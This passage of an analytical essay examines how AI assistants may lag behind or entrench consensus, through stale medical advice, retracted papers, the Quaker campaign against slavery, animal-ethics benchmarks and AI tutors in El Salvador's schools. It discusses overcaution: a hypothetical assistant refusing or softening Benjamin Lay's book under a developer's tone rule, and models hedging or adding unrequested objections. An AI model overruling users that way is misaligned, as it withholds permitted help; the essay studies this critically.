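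An AI could easily have kept giving the old advice, because a reversal in medicine doesn't delete what people wrote before it. Suppose writers produced 1,000 web pages a year telling parents to avoid peanuts from 2000 to 2017, and 1,000 a year giving the new advice after that. If nobody took the old pages down, there would not be as many new pages as old ones until 2034. In reality, a reversal sets off a burst of writing, and much of it explains that the advice has changed, which gives a model a reason to prefer the newer version. That probably protects the peanut advice, but smaller reversals get much less coverage.

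In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the age of the text used to train several early open models. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's version each model predicted best. They call that date the model's effective cutoff, and it can differ greatly from the cutoff the developer reports. The training text of the RedPajama models included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model they examined best predicted the versions from 2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its training text were older than 2023.

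Most of the old pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. A collection gathered in 2023 can include copies of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016, and developers' software for removing duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly.

Developers can correct for this. The Pile, an older training collection, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and the effective cutoff of models trained on it closely matched that date. Without the extra copies, the cutoff moved earlier. A developer can therefore make new text outweigh old text if it knows which text is new and which is correct. These models are several generations old, and most companies do not publish enough about their training text for outsiders to tell whether they have solved the problem. The method also measures which wording a model predicts best, which is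 not quite the same as which fact it would give in an answer.

One possible remedy is more training on recent text, but this can damage what a model has already learned. *LLMLagBench*, a 2025 paper on detecting training cutoffs, warns of this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Retracted papers, and what looking things up can fix

A retraction is a small-scale reversal, but the withdrawn paper mostly stays online, as do the news stories about it and the articles that cite it. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) examined 217 papers that had drawn a lot of public attention and had been retracted by journals or questioned by critics. The researchers asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model, to rate each paper's quality 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned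 a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. It answered yes, or leaned that way, two-thirds of the time.

In the first test, the model was not asked about retractions, and some of them may have come after its knowledge cutoff. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, addressed both problems by asking three open models directly whether 161 of the papers had been retracted. All 161 had been, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Their answers were wrongly "no" for 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers. The reason given was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, so the wording of the question may have led the models to check only that text.

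When Thelwall gave the models the full text of ordinary papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. All three models missed the same 125 retracted papers. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share about 98 misses, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

These models had no web access. Retrieval should help, because a retraction notice is public and usually easy to find. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7 and Gemini for 6. SciSpace,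 ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for searching the research literature, did so for none.

Strikingly, the specialist tools did worst. A literature search can find a retracted paper but miss the retraction notice, so the user gets a bad source with a genuine citation. The scoring was strict, though. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it had been retracted counted as wrong. The sample was also small, and the researchers ran the tests between June and September 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models.

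Some questions, such as how to register to vote, obviously need a current answer, but a parent who asks when a baby can have peanut butter gives no sign that the answer has changed. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a model with a search tool may not recognise that a question is time-sensitive, or may retrieve incomplete results. To avoid missing such questions, developers could have assistants search on every medical question, but this would make answers somewhat slower and more expensive.

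Even perfect retrieval would only bring an AI up to date with the current consensus. It would have corrected an AI's answer about peanut allergy in 2017 and about ulcers in 1994. In 1985, it would have returned Warren and Marshall's report along with hundreds of reviews and textbooks that still attributed ulcers to acid.

### Asking an AI from the past

The ulcer table above is guesswork, and asking a modern chatbot to pretend it is 1955 would not provide the missing evidence. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that a model trained on modern text has absorbed what happened later, and that no instruction can fully remove this knowledge. They and colleagues therefore built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text from before a given date. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar Polish-language models, the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters (the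 adjustable numbers that training sets), were trained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

Researchers could use the 1946 model to test part of the ulcer story by asking it many times what causes ulcers and counting how often its answers mention bacteria. If they almost never did, that would support Radomski and colleagues' claim that the idea had faded before Palmer. Testing the answers for 1955 or 1985 would require models with later cutoffs, and copyright makes the later text harder to obtain. In the United States, only works published through 1930 were in the public domain when Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters.

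Suitable models already exist for the peanut case. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes ChronoGPT, a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Its developers wanted to test forecasts with models that had no information about later events. Anyone could also ask each version when to first give a baby peanuts, and see how long after 2008, 2015 and 2017 the answer changed. That would directly measure the delay caused by stale text, at least for models of that size.

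Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that a model whose training text was supposed to end in 1930 can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because old books can carry modern introductions and library records sometimes give the wrong date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,344 historical events, partly to check whether their own model contained information from after its cutoff.

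Post-training can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to hold a conversation using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but they also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers. After this process, an earlier version talked in lists, like a website. Luo and colleagues instead restricted their model's training answers to vocabulary from the historical documents. Post-training matters for the ulcer question because it produces much of an assistant's deference to consensus. A model built only from old text shows what that text would have led it to say, but researchers must still decide how far a 1955 developer would have told it to side with the experts.

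These models can also be out of date even for the period their training text covers. When asked who the current US president was, talkie once answered Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. In another answer, quoted in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, it said "Mr. Buchanan", who left office in 1861.

A more ambitious test would give Palmer's paper and Freedberg and Barron's to a model trained on text from the period, and ask whether Palmer's conclusion followed. That would show whether an AI of the time could have questioned the consensus instead of repeating it. For now a failure would prove little, because talkie does worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough pre-1931 text survives to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the assistants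 researchers use today.

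## The campaign against slavery: how AI might treat moral views held by few

No experiment could have shown slaveholders that slavery was wrong, in the way that a better stain would have shown doctors the bacteria in the stomach. Opponents of slavery had to change minds by argument, example and protest. This took 88 years among the Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, from a first written protest in 1688 to a ban on slaveholding in 1776. Minutes and petitions survive from much of that time, so historians can follow who raised the issue and how others put it off.

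### From Germantown to the ban of 1776

The Quakers, a Protestant group, ran their affairs through local monthly meetings, quarterly meetings above those, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting for the whole region. A meeting acted only when its members reached general agreement, which they took to reflect God's will.

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against slavery based on the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they want to be treated. Their monthly meeting replied that the matter was too weighty for it to "meddle with", according to the transcript of the protest by Hendericks, up de Graeff and colleagues. It sent the protest to the quarterly meeting, which sent it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgment because the question also concerned Quakers elsewhere. None of the three replies said that the four men were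 wrong. The protest was then forgotten until a Quaker journal printed it in 1844, as Mueller recounts in *Protest, 1688*.

Later petitioners did slightly better. *Quakers and Slavery* (Soderlund, 1985) describes how the Yearly Meeting advised members in 1696 not to encourage the import of slaves. In 1716, after repeated petitions from Quakers in Chester, it asked members to avoid buying newly imported slaves, but added that this was "only caution and not Censure". Many of the men who guided the meeting owned slaves. Dissenters could not easily bypass them and appeal to other Quakers, because a board of overseers vetted what members published and until 1753 prohibited every paper against slavery. Anyone who published without permission risked disownment (expulsion).

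Benjamin Lay, a former sailor who had seen slavery in Barbados, published anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* tells how he took his book straight to the printer Benjamin Franklin in 1738. In the book, Lay called slaveholding "the greatest Sin in the World" and likened a leader of the Yearly Meeting to a beast from the Book of Revelation. That September he stood up at the Yearly Meeting, ran a sword through a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice, and spattered the slaveholders near him. The overseers condemned the book he had published, and his local meeting expelled him.

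John Woolman instead waited to submit his essay against slavery. He drafted it in 1746 and gave it to the overseers in 1754, after opponents of slavery had taken control of the Yearly Meeting. The overseers approved it, and it reached more readers than any earlier antislavery essay by a Quaker, Kaharas writes in *Some Considerations*. The Yearly Meeting issued its own condemnation of slavery that year, using very similar arguments. In 1758 it began to discipline members who traded slaves, and in 1774 it banned buying and selling them. In 1776 it told Quakers to disown anyone who refused to free their slaves, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*. Many members had sold their slaves instead of freeing them, Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* reports.

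Opponents of slavery could appeal to the Golden Rule in 1688 as easily as in 1754, so the delay had little to do with a missing argument. They struggled to get a hearing because each meeting could pass the question to another. The Germantown four also had few allies. By contrast, Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom* describes how Anthony Benezet, who campaigned alongside Woolman, later wrote to sympathisers as far away as the Methodist leader John Wesley. Dissenters also needed a way to publish, which the overseers controlled.

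It is harder to say whether they also needed people to tolerate offence. Soderlund calls Lay the wrong man for 1738 and credits the patient reformers, who also won support by weakening their aims. But she thinks Lay probably encouraged the younger opponents of slavery who later took over. Benjamin Rush, Lay's first biographer, believed that only a temper as severe as Lay's could rouse people. Few Quakers wrote down what they thought of Lay, so historians cannot settle the question from the records.

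### How a minority changes a norm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "norm entrepreneur" in the 1990s for a person who sets out to change what a society regards as right. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the process into three stages. Norm entrepreneurs first persuade a critical mass of people. Many more then join in a cascade, partly to fit in. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop debating it. They were writing about relations between states, but the Quaker case fits their stages fairly well, with the cascade starting around 1754. Finnemore and Sikkink also observed that people who challenge a norm may have to behave inappropriately by its standards, as Lay did.

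Earlier estimates of the critical mass ran from 10% to 40% of a group. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large it must be with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different one.

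In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% were. The largest minority that failed to spread the new name was 21%, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

Players lost nothing by giving up a name for a face, whereas a Quaker who gave up slaveholding lost property and labour. The players also met at random, so nobody could exclude a confederate. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their mathematical model, the threshold rises when people remember more of their past encounters, though it stays below half.

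The experiment did not include an AI, but rough arithmetic shows how one might affect the result if people gave it the same weight as another player. Suppose a fifth of everyone's exchanges were with an assistant that always used the old name. A committed 25% of the people would then account for only 20% of exchanges, less than the largest minority that failed to change the name. If the assistant always used the new name, about 6% of the people would bring the total to 25%. Whoever chose the assistant's default could therefore preserve a convention or overturn it.

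### Where an assistant could get in the way

If Pennsylvania's Quakers had used a consensus-anchored AI in the 1730s, a member with doubts might have asked it whether owning slaves was wrong. The assistant might have replied that most Christians, including respected Friends, accepted the practice, and that a few critics on the fringe objected. This answer would have reported opinion accurately but given the member little reason to read what the critics had written.

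Lay then asks for help with his book. The assistant might refuse because the draft abuses people by name, or it might return something milder. The milder book could have persuaded more readers, since Woolman's calm essay did well. But Lay thought the offence was necessary, and an assistant following a developer's rule about tone would have overruled him without anyone considering his particular case.

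The effect on ordinary drafting would be harder to notice. Suppose the clerk at Chester writes the meeting's petition with an assistant trained on decades of cautious Quaker minutes. The draft is a little closer to what meetings usually say, and the clerk, who is busy, accepts it. If every clerk does the same, the petitions show less disagreement than there is, and people who privately oppose slavery have more trouble finding one another. The clerk's own opinion may also change, since Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted users' views.

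An assistant could also have helped the dissenters a great deal. It could have fixed the Germantown men's awkward English in seconds. If the 1688 protest had been in its records, it could have told the Chester petitioners in 1711 that other Quakers had made a similar case 23 years before. An assistant can refuse to help with a pamphlet, but it can't expel the person who writes it unaided. Its power would be closer to the overseers' if readers also relied on it to decide what was worth reading.

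### What models say about animals

Lay refused to eat meat because he believed that animals were also "God's creatures". Nearly everyone now agrees with him about slavery, but on meat he would still be in a small minority. The moral status of animals is therefore a useful way to test how AI systems treat a view that few people now hold.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 AI models for speciesism, meaning discrimination based on species. The researchers compiled 1,003 everyday statements, such as a remark about loving a new pigskin jacket, and asked the models whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86% as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. In 1713, Quakers in London similarly admitted that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule but declined to forbid it.

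The models' verdicts followed Western custom. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur, which many places restrict, 38% of those about hunting and 28% of those about meat. Newer models were not reliably more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements. In a separate test, the researchers gave four models the start of a sentence about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models objected or refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but continued approvingly, or at least without objection, 59% of the time when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

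On more abstract questions, the models showed less bias against animals than people did. On a questionnaire where a higher score means more speciesism, Americans averaged about 3.6 out of 7, and the seven models tested scored between 1.8 and 3.3. When a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental capacity both needed the same medicine, people favoured the human and the models showed no preference. But the models nearly always chose to save one human from a sinking boat over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than people showed. The questionnaire was probably in the models' training data, so they may have learned the expected answers.

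These results don't show that AI holds back moral change. The 34% figure has no human comparison, and a sample of meat-eaters might well have condemned fewer of the statements. The models also had to choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", so they couldn't answer that people disagree, and all of them date from mid-2025 or earlier. A related 2025 benchmark by Kanepajs and colleagues used Reddit posts and synthetic questions to test for answers that risk harm to animals.

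More importantly, a model's verdict on a jacket is weak evidence of whether it would help an animal-rights campaigner write a leaflet. Researchers could test that directly by asking models for the best cases for and against eating meat, then comparing how often they refuse, hedge or add unrequested objections. The closest evidence is mildly encouraging. When asked to respond to common stereotypes about animals, such as the claim that animals have no minds, four models objected 60% of the time and mostly gave a balanced discussion otherwise. AI may therefore support a minority where its opponents rely on factual mistakes, even if the AI doesn't endorse the minority's moral conclusion.

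### Training a model on moral change

Developers usually train models on what people prefer now. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose training models on how values have changed, so that the models might keep up with moral progress or even anticipate it. The researchers gathered 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They then used 5,104 questions to measure each model's values on 19 scales.

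The framework sets three tasks. In the first, an AI has to stay close to the stand-ins' values as the centuries pass. In the second, it sees preferences only up to a given century and scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. The third adds the feedback loop from the lock-in hypothesis, so the stand-ins also learn from the AI, and the score depends on how far they move along the path that history took.

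Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. One retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, and the other extends the past trend and trains on the forecast. Simple retraining scored highest on the prediction task, at 31.7, against 31.3 for the best forecast. On the feedback task, a more elaborate forecast scored highest, by 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the gaps are too small to favour either method.

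ProgressGym shows that researchers can turn moral change into a measurable task, but it is far from producing an AI that would have sided with Lay. Its historical models are built on Llama 3, which, unlike talkie and Ranke-4B, had already learned from modern text, and ProgressGym acknowledges that they reflect past values only to a limited extent. Each step also covers a century, longer than the whole Quaker campaign took.

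The framework learns from trends and avoids taking a moral position by treating whatever people came to believe later as progress. But the Atlantic slave trade was still growing in 1700, so an AI that extended the trend could have predicted wider acceptance of slavery. The early signs of change came from a few dissenters, and the overseers kept most of their arguments out of print.

### Should AI filter out fringe moral views?

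Most moral views that hardly anyone holds are probably wrong, and some are vicious. For every early abolitionist like Benjamin Lay, there may be dozens of people who want to expel a minority or take the vote away from women. An assistant that steered users away from all such views would be right far more often than wrong, just as an AI that sides with medical consensus is usually right.

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to worry about the exceptions. The first is that almost every past society committed grave wrongs, such as slavery or torture, while many of its members sincerely thought they were behaving well. It would be quite a coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. The second is that there are so many ways to go wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices is not a catastrophe should be only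 about 46% sure (0.95¹⁵) that none of them is. To be 95% sure about all 15, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

Animals are one example. US slaughterhouses kill about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing those pigs is as wrong as killing a million people.

The 46% figure depends on the practices being independent. If one sound moral outlook supports all 15, the right figure could be close to 95%. Williams replies that a full list would be much longer than 15. Williams adds that some possible errors are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which makes it more likely that at least one is real. The argument also depends on there being moral facts to be wrong about, but even someone who rejects moral facts can expect to regret some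 of their present values after learning more.

Williams's conclusion can hold even if most fringe views are bad. If 1 in 100 is right, a filter based on popularity removes it along with the other 99, and it may matter more than all the rest. It would also be hard to identify by its supporters. Early opponents of slavery included a breakaway sect, which published one of the first antislavery tracts in 1693, and Lay, who lived in a cave.

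But Williams wants good ideas to outcompete bad ones, not every idea to get equal exposure. He fears that bad ideas often survive, such as the false claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. An assistant that wrote a persuasive leaflet for every cause would also help the bad ideas, which outnumber the good ones.

A better rule would separate arguing for a view from harming people to promote it. Lay once kidnapped a Quaker child to show the parents how enslaved families felt. An assistant should have refused to help with that, but it could have helped with his book, and told anyone who asked how few people agreed with him and the best argument for his view. Some bad arguments would spread further under this rule, but that seems acceptable as long as readers can also get a good reply to them.

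Williams also urges societies to keep their policies easy to reverse, since they can't tell in advance which ones are mistakes. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment restoring that power. Supporters hoped it would prevent a civil war. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the country instead adopted an amendment that abolished slavery.

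## Same-sex marriage and AI in schools: belief change between generations

Almost none of the Quakers who set aside the Germantown protest against slavery in 1688 could have lived to see Quakers ban slaveholding in 1776. A society can reverse its view without anyone changing their mind, if each new generation sees the matter differently from the one it replaces. Demographers call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in the same span of years. AI systems have now begun to teach children. If a generation learned its parents' average opinion from an AI tutor, society's view would not change as that generation replaced its parents.

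### Changed minds and new generations

The share of Americans who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, according to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*. The figures come from the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972.

To see where such a change comes from, researchers split the population into cohorts and calculate two quantities:

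changed minds = sum over cohorts of (average share of the population × change in support)

cohort replacement = sum over cohorts of (average support × change in share of the population)

The averages are of the values at the start and end dates, and the two quantities add up to the total change in opinion. If a cohort has no members at one date, its support at the other date replaces the missing figure.

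Accounts of the rise in support for same-sex marriage differ in how much they emphasize younger generations replacing older ones. In 2010, 64% of people under 30 supported it, compared with 27% of those aged 70 and over. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (2011) describes this gap as a major contributor to the trend. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* points out that support rose at roughly the same rate in every generation, though older generations started lower, so replacement cannot be the whole explanation.

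The survey's figures allow a rough check. Support rose 35 points, from 11% in 1988 to 46% in 2010. About 40% of adults in 2010 were under 40, and so had not been adults in 1988. If 64% of them had supported same-sex marriage, the same rate as among the under-30s, and support among everyone older had stayed at 11%, overall support would have reached only 32%. On these assumptions, replacement accounts for about 21 of the 35 points, and people changing their minds accounts for the other 14. Changed minds probably contributed more than this, because people in their thirties were presumably less supportive than people in their twenties, and some of them had changed their minds since turning 18.

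The oldest group gives the clearest evidence that people changed their views. People aged 70 or over in 2010 had been at least 48 in 1988, when 11% of the country supported same-sex marriage. They are unlikely to have been more supportive than the country as a whole then, yet 27% of them were in favour by 2010. Many must have changed their minds in middle age or later.

It is harder to say why people changed their minds about same-sex marriage. According to The Society Pages, when Pew asked people in 2013 what had changed their minds, about a third mentioned knowing someone gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. But people are not always good judges of what persuaded them, and Lee and Mutz (2018) found little evidence about what had changed people's views, as opposed to which groups held them.

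### How settled adult opinions are

On most questions adults seem to change less. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how people hold opinions. In the first, people keep updating their beliefs as new information arrives. In the second, early experiences give people settled dispositions, and later changes in their answers are mostly temporary.

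Interviewing the same people three times can separate these accounts. Suppose a woman gives one answer in 2006 and a different one in 2008. If she has changed her mind, her 2010 answer should be closer to her 2008 answer. If she has a settled view and sometimes answers carelessly, her 2006 answer should predict her 2010 answer just as well as her 2008 answer does. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, and the results fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating.

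"Somewhat" allows for a good deal of change, and a few years may be too short to see it. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six panels that had run for much longer. It argues that early experience leaves a lasting mark but adults can still change, citing growing evidence of shifts after major life events.

Same-sex marriage was constantly argued about in public, and many Americans discovered that a friend or relative was gay. Few issues get that much attention. On less discussed issues, such as how a country should treat its prisoners, more of any change in opinion probably has to come from young people who start out with a different view. An AI tutor that taught the prevailing view would do the most harm on these issues.

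### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck claimed something similar about scientists. He thought a new scientific truth gains acceptance more because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it than because the opponents are persuaded.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to the fields of eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Early deaths suit such a study because their timing is usually unrelated to how the field is doing. The working-paper version covers 452 of these scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large number of them became highly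 cited.

This supports only part of Planck's claim. The study measured who published, not what they believed, so it cannot show whether established scientists changed their minds. Many of the newcomers came from other fields and were not necessarily young. Azoulay and colleagues attribute their earlier absence to intellectual, social and resource barriers, and conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". A rise of 8.6% also does not suggest that fields stand still until a star dies. Ulcer specialists, for example, changed their minds without waiting for the doubters to retire.

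AI could lower some of these barriers. An outsider can spend an evening asking an assistant to explain an unfamiliar field, without worrying about offending the field's leading figure. But that figure's papers and textbooks remain in the training text after their death, so the assistant may still give newcomers that person's view as the answer, much as it might give parents the old advice on peanuts. Developers replace their models every few months, but a new model is not a new generation in Planck's sense if it is trained on much the same literature.

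### What a tutor could do to the arithmetic

Suppose half of a population is old and half is young, and that 20% of the old and 60% of the young support some reform. Overall support is 40%. Some decades later the old make up 20% of the population, the earlier young 50% and new entrants 30%. If the entrants think as the young did, support reaches

0.2 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 60% = 52%.

If AI tutors have instead taught the entrants views that match the earlier average, so that 40% of them support the reform, overall support reaches only 46%. The rise is half as large, and nobody has changed their mind in either case.

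The table continues the example. At each later step, the oldest 30% die and a new 30% enter, and the tutors teach the new entrants the previous step's average.

| Step | Entrants think as the young did | Tutors teach the previous average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 46% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 47% |
| 4 | 60% | 47% |

By step 4, everyone who formed a view without a tutor has died. Support then stays close to 47% indefinitely, because each group of entrants copies a mixture of views from earlier groups, who had also copied theirs.

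The example exaggerates what a tutor can do. Entrants are 30% of the population, so a one-point change in their support changes the total by 0.3 points. If tutors pulled the entrants only a fifth of the way towards the old average, to 56%, support at step 1 would be 50.8% instead of 52%. The example also assumes that adults never change their minds, but millions of American adults did over same-sex marriage. Nor do tutors have to teach the average view. The models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested showed less bias against animals than the public did on abstract questions, so on some issues tutors might put the young further ahead of their parents.

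### A textbook that shifted a generation

Evidence that common teaching materials can change the beliefs of a whole cohort comes from China. Chinese provinces introduced a new set of senior high school textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, so Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, could compare students of the same age who had studied different books. Comparing people who left school before and after a reform would not isolate the effect of the textbooks because, as Yuchtman (2023) points out, different cohorts also live through different times.

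Suppose trust in officials rises by five points from one year's students to the next in a province that has just switched, and by two points in a province that has not. The two points reflect whatever else was changing in the country, so the estimated effect of the reform is the other three.

Cantoni and colleagues read government documents to find out which attitudes the reform was meant to produce, and identified the matching changes in the textbooks. They then surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University and found that the reform had often produced the intended attitudes. According to an earlier summary of the results, quoted by the economist Blattman, students who had used the new books held different views on political participation and democracy, trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed.

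Peking University is among the most selective in China, and the government had changed the college entrance exams along with the textbooks. The university's students had therefore studied the new material harder than most, and some may have answered the survey the way they had learned to answer the exam. The students were also only a few years out of school, so the survey cannot show how long the effect lasts.

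An AI tutor could influence pupils more than a textbook does because it can answer their doubts, or less because its wording varies from one pupil to the next. It is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare two editions of a textbook, as these researchers did, but a conversation with a tutor normally leaves no public copy.

### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced an agreement with El Salvador's government to bring its assistant, Grok, into public schools. xAI (2025) said Grok would reach more than 5,000 schools and over a million students within two years. The company promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring that adapts to each pupil, and said it would develop the system with the government.

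xAI did not publish a price. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said in an interview that El Salvador had got Grok for free, as Martínez (2026), in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*, reports. Nor did the company explain who decides what Grok tells pupils.

The government presumably has a lot of influence over the tutoring, since it is meant to follow the government's curriculum. The education ministry is replacing what it calls outdated curricula and distributing six million new textbooks, according to El Salvador INFO's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*. President Nayib Bukele has also banned inclusive language in state schools, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025), and a tutor aligned with the curriculum would probably have to follow the ban. But xAI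 trains Grok and writes its standing instructions, which it has changed abruptly before. If a pupil asks whether Bukele's campaign against gangs has been fair, the answer may depend on choices by both the president's officials and xAI's staff, and neither the pupil nor the teacher can see which group made which choices.

By late 2026 the tutors had reached about a fifth of the schools in the agreement. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the wider reform started in ten schools in 2024 and aims to reach about 500,000 students. That is half the number in xAI's announcement. According to Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026), Bukele said in September that more than 1,000 schools had joined and that all public schools would do so within 18 months. It is unclear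 how many of them use Grok. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two other developers of the AI tools, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The World Bank (2026) is supporting school modernisation with a $501 million loan, which the education ministry will use for grades 2 to 11.

In June, 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA tests for individual schools. Their scores in reading, mathematics and science were comparable to the averages for Germany and Sweden. Bukele himself cautioned against reading too much into this. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that the schools had adequate buildings and internet connections, that their communities wanted to take part, and that they received teacher training and other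 support along with the tutors. Nationally, El Salvador scored 346 in mathematics, 366 in reading and 385 in science in PISA 2025. The science score was 12 points higher than in 2022, and the other two had barely changed (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results*, 2026).

None of these results concerns what pupils believe. Trials of AI tutors elsewhere in 2026 also measured grades and test scores, and none appears to have measured changes in pupils' political or moral views. The closest evidence is about how critically pupils use AI. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) found that, among frequent AI users, pupils tended to do better in PISA if they used AI to help them learn and their schools had taught them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. This is only a correlation, but such lessons might also make pupils less likely to absorb an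 AI tutor's opinions without noticing.

### One tutor or thousands of teachers

AI tutors may well broaden what pupils hear. A child in a village school may get one teacher's opinion on every subject, and El Salvador INFO reports that the average Salvadoran leaves education after 7.4 years. A tutor can explain what several religions teach about marriage, and a pupil can ask it privately about things that would cause trouble in class. A gay teenager with no one else to ask might benefit a great deal. Tutors that teach only mathematics will have little influence on moral views in any case.

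However, a generation can hear fewer views overall even if each of its members hears more. Suppose the teachers of 100 classes favour ten different views on some question, and each class hears only its own teacher's view. If an AI tutor then presents the three most common views to every class, each pupil hears three views instead of one, but the other seven are no longer taught in any class. Lay's view of slavery would have been among those seven. A curious pupil can still ask the tutor for other views, but only if they suspect that there are any.

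Countries may also use different AI tutors. In Lima, an AI mathematics tutor and career coach has reached 85 public schools since March 2026, in a programme whose partners include Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America’s Schools* (2026). Different tutors would preserve some variety between Peruvians and Salvadorans, but not among pupils within either country.

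El Salvador could measure how much its AI tutors influence pupils' beliefs. If Bukele keeps to the timetable, every public school will have the tutors by about March 2028. Until then, some pupils will use them while others of the same age do not, as with the textbooks in China. Researchers could survey both groups on questions such as trust in government and gay rights, but only before the last school joins, because after that there will be no comparison group. The pilot schools would make a poor comparison because their communities volunteered, but the ministry could use a lottery to decide when each remaining school gets the tutors.

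## Tiananmen, Grok and Grokipedia: who decides what AI says about the past

A tutor that follows a government's curriculum must eventually cover that government's past. For China, the hardest episode to cover is June 1989, when soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, while clearing pro-democracy protesters from central Beijing. The government has never published a full account, and its censors delete nearly every mention of the killings.

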